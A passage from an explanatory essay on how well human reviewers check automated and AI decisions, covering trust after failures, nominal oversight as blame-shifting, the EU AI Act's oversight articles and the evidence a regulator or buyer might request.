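Stated preferences are an uncertain guide to behaviour. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten studies that compared predictions from choice experiments with what people later did. The predictions were right for 89% of the people who took up an option but for only 52% of those who didn't. At those rates, if half of a population would really use a service, a choice experiment would predict that 68% would use it. About a third of the predicted users would not use the service, and about a sixth of the predicted non-users would.

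People may dislike losing a human check but still use the service, since they often have no alternative. A patient can't usually choose how the hospital reads a scan, and a passenger may dislike having one pilot but still want the cheapest ticket. Pearce and colleagues predict that replacing one of the two readers with AI would lower attendance by 5.3% among women who had been screened before, but they note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in screening. People also ride in robotaxis from which companies have removed the safety monitors, but these riders chose to, so their behaviour doesn't show what everyone else would accept.

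Surveys are most useful for finding out what worries people and what information they want. They can't show that people would refuse a service without a human check, let alone that the check works.

### Trust after a failure

Trust also changes with experience. In an experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump sometimes malfunctioned. The operators' trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually.

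It is reasonable for trust to recover slowly if nobody knows why the machine failed or whether it will fail again. But people can lose more trust than the evidence justifies. After a million decisions without an error, the 95% upper bound on a machine's error rate is 3 per million. A single error raises it to about 4.7 per million, so a machine that was safe enough by a wide margin probably still is, unless the error reveals a wider fault, such as a bug in every copy of the software. While trust remains low, checkers may also overrule more correct decisions.

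Silent failures can raise trust. In the experiment with automated search feeds, people who missed the errors came to trust the automation more. High trust can therefore result from poor checking.

Trust questionnaires are a poor way to judge whether people are checking a machine properly. Researchers including Bailey and Scerbo, and Bagheri and Jamieson, have found only a weak link between trust ratings and monitoring. Checking depends on many things besides trust, such as a person's other work and how hard the evidence is to reach. An inspector who trusts a machine completely may still check it carefully because the job requires it. A nurse may distrust an alarm but have no time to investigate. An organisation that wants to know whether people check should record what they look at.

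### When a check exists mainly on paper

Ben Green argues that an ineffective human check can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. In his view, the policies still help governments justify adopting flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can tell anyone who objects that a person makes the final decision. They can say this even though nobody has shown that the human check corrects the algorithm's errors.

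Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

A nominal check can also shift blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator may take the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

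The death in Tempe partly fits this description. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She could have watched the road instead of her phone, but she had no control over Uber's weak supervision or its removal of other protections.

### What people can add besides catching errors

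Some defenders of human involvement accept that people catch few errors but value them for other reasons, the most practical being that they can hear appeals. In Horvath and colleagues' experiment, a right of appeal raised both acceptance and perceived fairness. Appeals also have an advantage over ordinary review, because the applicant has a strong reason to look for an error and may have evidence that the machine lacked. A loan officer hearing an appeal may see a corrected payslip that was not in the file used by the scoring system and ordinary reviewers. But appeals reveal only errors that somebody notices and wants to correct, so they won't expose a fraudster who gets a loan with a forged payslip.

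People can also supply context. A social worker who has visited a family knows things that are not in the file, which is one reason to keep human discretion in child protection. That is a good reason to let the social worker add evidence or make the decision, but not to have a distant official approve the machine's recommendation from the same file.

Accountability is harder to judge, because people affected by a decision may reasonably want someone who must explain it and answer for it. Elish's argument is a reason to choose that person carefully. If a reviewer has only 15 seconds per case, responsibility for the errors they miss fairly belongs to the manager who set that pace, not to the reviewer.

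Finally, reassurance can itself prevent harm. Pearce and colleagues told respondents that screening finds about 60 cancers among every 10,000 women. If replacing one of the two readers with AI reduced attendance by the predicted 5.3%, screening would miss about three of those cancers, even if the remaining reader and the AI were as accurate as two human readers. A screening programme might therefore be right to keep a second reader who adds nothing to accuracy, at least until women have seen convincing results. However, Pearce and colleagues predict that the AI's accuracy would affect attendance much more. Attendance would be 21.9% lower with an AI that is better than 62% of radiologists than with one that is better than all of them.

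These are all legitimate reasons to involve people, but an organisation should say which applies. If the person is there to hear appeals, the organisation should measure how quickly they respond and how often they correct a decision. It shouldn't also claim that having this person makes the machine's other decisions safer.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used to score credit or select job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

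- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These conditions are sensible, and a reviewer without the authority to overrule the machine would clearly fail them. But neither article sets a minimum catch rate. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks more generally for listing what overseers must do without addressing whether they realistically can. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak protection, since teaching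 people about it has had mixed results.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks people out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so it may not apply in some of the cases that matter most.

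Where it does apply, either person can reject a match. In the running example, this arrangement did slightly more harm than having no check. It makes more sense here if a wrong rejection only means the authorities lose a lead, while a false match could get an innocent person arrested. But the two people see only the matches that the system reports, so they can't catch the ones it misses.

The benefit also depends on the two people verifying "separately", as the Act requires. The Act's introductory recitals suggest that having the system automatically log each person's verification could be enough. A log can show that two people pressed a button, but not that the second formed an opinion before hearing the first person's. Nurses at the children's hospital completed most of their required double checks, but hardly any were independent.

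An EU amendment in force since July has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Most organisations therefore still have time to measure their checkers before they have to rely on them.

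### Evidence to request

A regulator or buyer who hears that "a human reviews every decision" should ask for:

- the machine's error rate without the checker, with its upper bound and the conditions in which someone measured it;
- the catch rate for each important type of error, from planted errors or past failures, at the normal pace of work;
- the number of wrong overrides by the same people, and how much harm a typical one does;
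- a list of the evidence the checkers can see that the machine did not supply, and proof that they use it;
- the date of the last test, and any changes since then to the machine, the workload or the staff;
- the name of whoever can slow the work down or stop the machine if the checkers can't keep up.

The supplier should also show that the check helps even if its true catch rate is at the low end of the measured range. In the running example, a team that catches 24 of 30 planted errors passes, because the low end of its range is above the break-even rate of about 50%. If the team catches only 18, its best estimate of 60% is still above break-even, but its 95% range is 41% to 77%, so the check could still be doing harm.

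If the supplier can't provide this evidence, the regulator or buyer should assess the machine as if it worked alone. A person may still be useful for handling appeals or explaining decisions, but the safety case should not assume they will catch errors that nobody has shown they can catch.
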